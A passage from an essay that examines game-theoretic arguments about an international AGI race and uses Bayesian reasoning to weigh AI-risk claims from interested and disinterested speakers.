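Suppose the states are evenly matched, so that each has a 0.5 chance of losing if both make the same choice (P = 0.5). Suppose also that the winner takes everything, so that the winner's advantage, W, is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. The safety level of a racing state, s, is 0.85. If B, the measure of speed gained by racing, is 1.5, as in one of the paper's main cases, then C must be at least about 1.6, which means the catastrophe would have to be much worse than defeat.

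Below 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are each stable. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considered defeat and loss of control equally bad, which corresponds to C = 0. The evenly matched states in this model would then race. If its rival paused, a state could raise its chance of a safe win from 50 to 69 per cent by racing. The case for restraint would therefore need a much higher chance of catastrophe, leaders who feared catastrophe far more than defeat, or the dangers of war and domestic tyranny, which the model leaves out.

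An advocate could also deny that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case it wouldn't have to finish first. But without a decisive advantage, there would be much less reason to rush. Their argument is therefore strongest against advocates like Aschenbrenner, who predicts that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate those without it.

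The assumption that states are well informed is also doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack on the project less likely. The paper calls it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless, but says a country might take that risk once it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

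Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres. They accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

### Why an interest doesn't refute a claim

Rejecting a claim because of who benefits from it is an ad hominem fallacy. An electricity company would profit if an AGI project needed 7.4 gigawatts, but the project's demand depends on how many chips it runs and how much power each one uses. Anyone with those figures can check the company's estimate.

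Katzke and Futerman's argument is similar. A reader can replace the 2 in their illustration with a 12 and see what happens without knowing who employs them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of them affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but someone who opposes a ban would get the same answer from the paper's formula.

A speaker's interest matters more when listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement or on secret evidence. They then have to ask how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false.

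Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a project's risk is high. A disinterested expert says "low" 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 20 per cent of the time when it is high. If the expert says "low", the chance that the risk is really high becomes:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%

Now suppose the speaker wants the project approved. This speaker also says "low" 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but 70 per cent of the time when it is high. After hearing "low", the legislator should put the chance that the risk is high at 0.21 / 0.84, or 25 per cent. The statement still lowers the estimate, but by five points instead of 21.

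If the same speaker says "high", the chance rises by 26 points to 0.09 / 0.16, or about 56 per cent. This admission against interest carries more weight than the speaker's reassurance because someone who wants approval has little reason to say "high" unless it is true.

| Speaker | Estimate after "low" | Estimate after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 9% | 77% |
| Interested speaker | 25% | 56% |
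| Interested speaker who rarely raises a false alarm | 23% | 87% |

With these numbers, the disinterested expert's warning would still be more persuasive than the admission. Both speakers raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but the disinterested expert is much more likely to warn when the risk is high. The speaker in the bottom row raises a false alarm only 2 per cent of the time, because a false alarm would do the project so much damage. This speaker's admission outweighs the disinterested expert's warning, which requires a false-alarm rate below 3.75 per cent.

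The same reassurance from many interested people adds less evidence than it might seem. It would take six speakers like the one in the middle row, who had each formed their view independently, to move the legislator as far as one disinterested expert. Six officials repeating one briefing would count as a single speaker. Critics' arguments can also share a source. For example, the philosopher Leonard Dung is an author of both *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

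Critics also make admissions that go against their own interests. Roussel and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest, but concede that the conditions for one currently look limited. This concession is more credible because a supporter of a ban would have preferred to find the conditions already in place.

### When nobody knows which way the interest runs

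This method works only if the listener knows which answer would benefit the speaker. That is often unclear for AI laboratories, because their warnings could bring them protective rules as well as unwelcome scrutiny.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The remark seems to go against his own interests, since he could lose control of his company. But he might have hoped to please officials who award contracts, or thought a takeover too unlikely for the remark to hurt him.

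Suppose the legislator thinks a laboratory is equally likely to want the risk to look low or high. If it wants the risk to look low, it behaves like the interested speaker in the middle row of the table. If it wants the risk to look high, it says "high" 90 per cent of the time when the risk is high and 70 per cent of the time when it is low. On average across the two cases, the laboratory says "high" 60 per cent of the time when the risk is high and 40 per cent of the time when it is low. Its warning would raise the legislator's estimate from 30 per cent to only 39 per cent, and its reassurance would lower it to 22 per cent.

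These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often laboratories, officials or campaigners are right about AI risk. Since the legislator would learn so little from the laboratory's opinion, it would be more useful to ask for its test results and let independent experts try to reproduce them.
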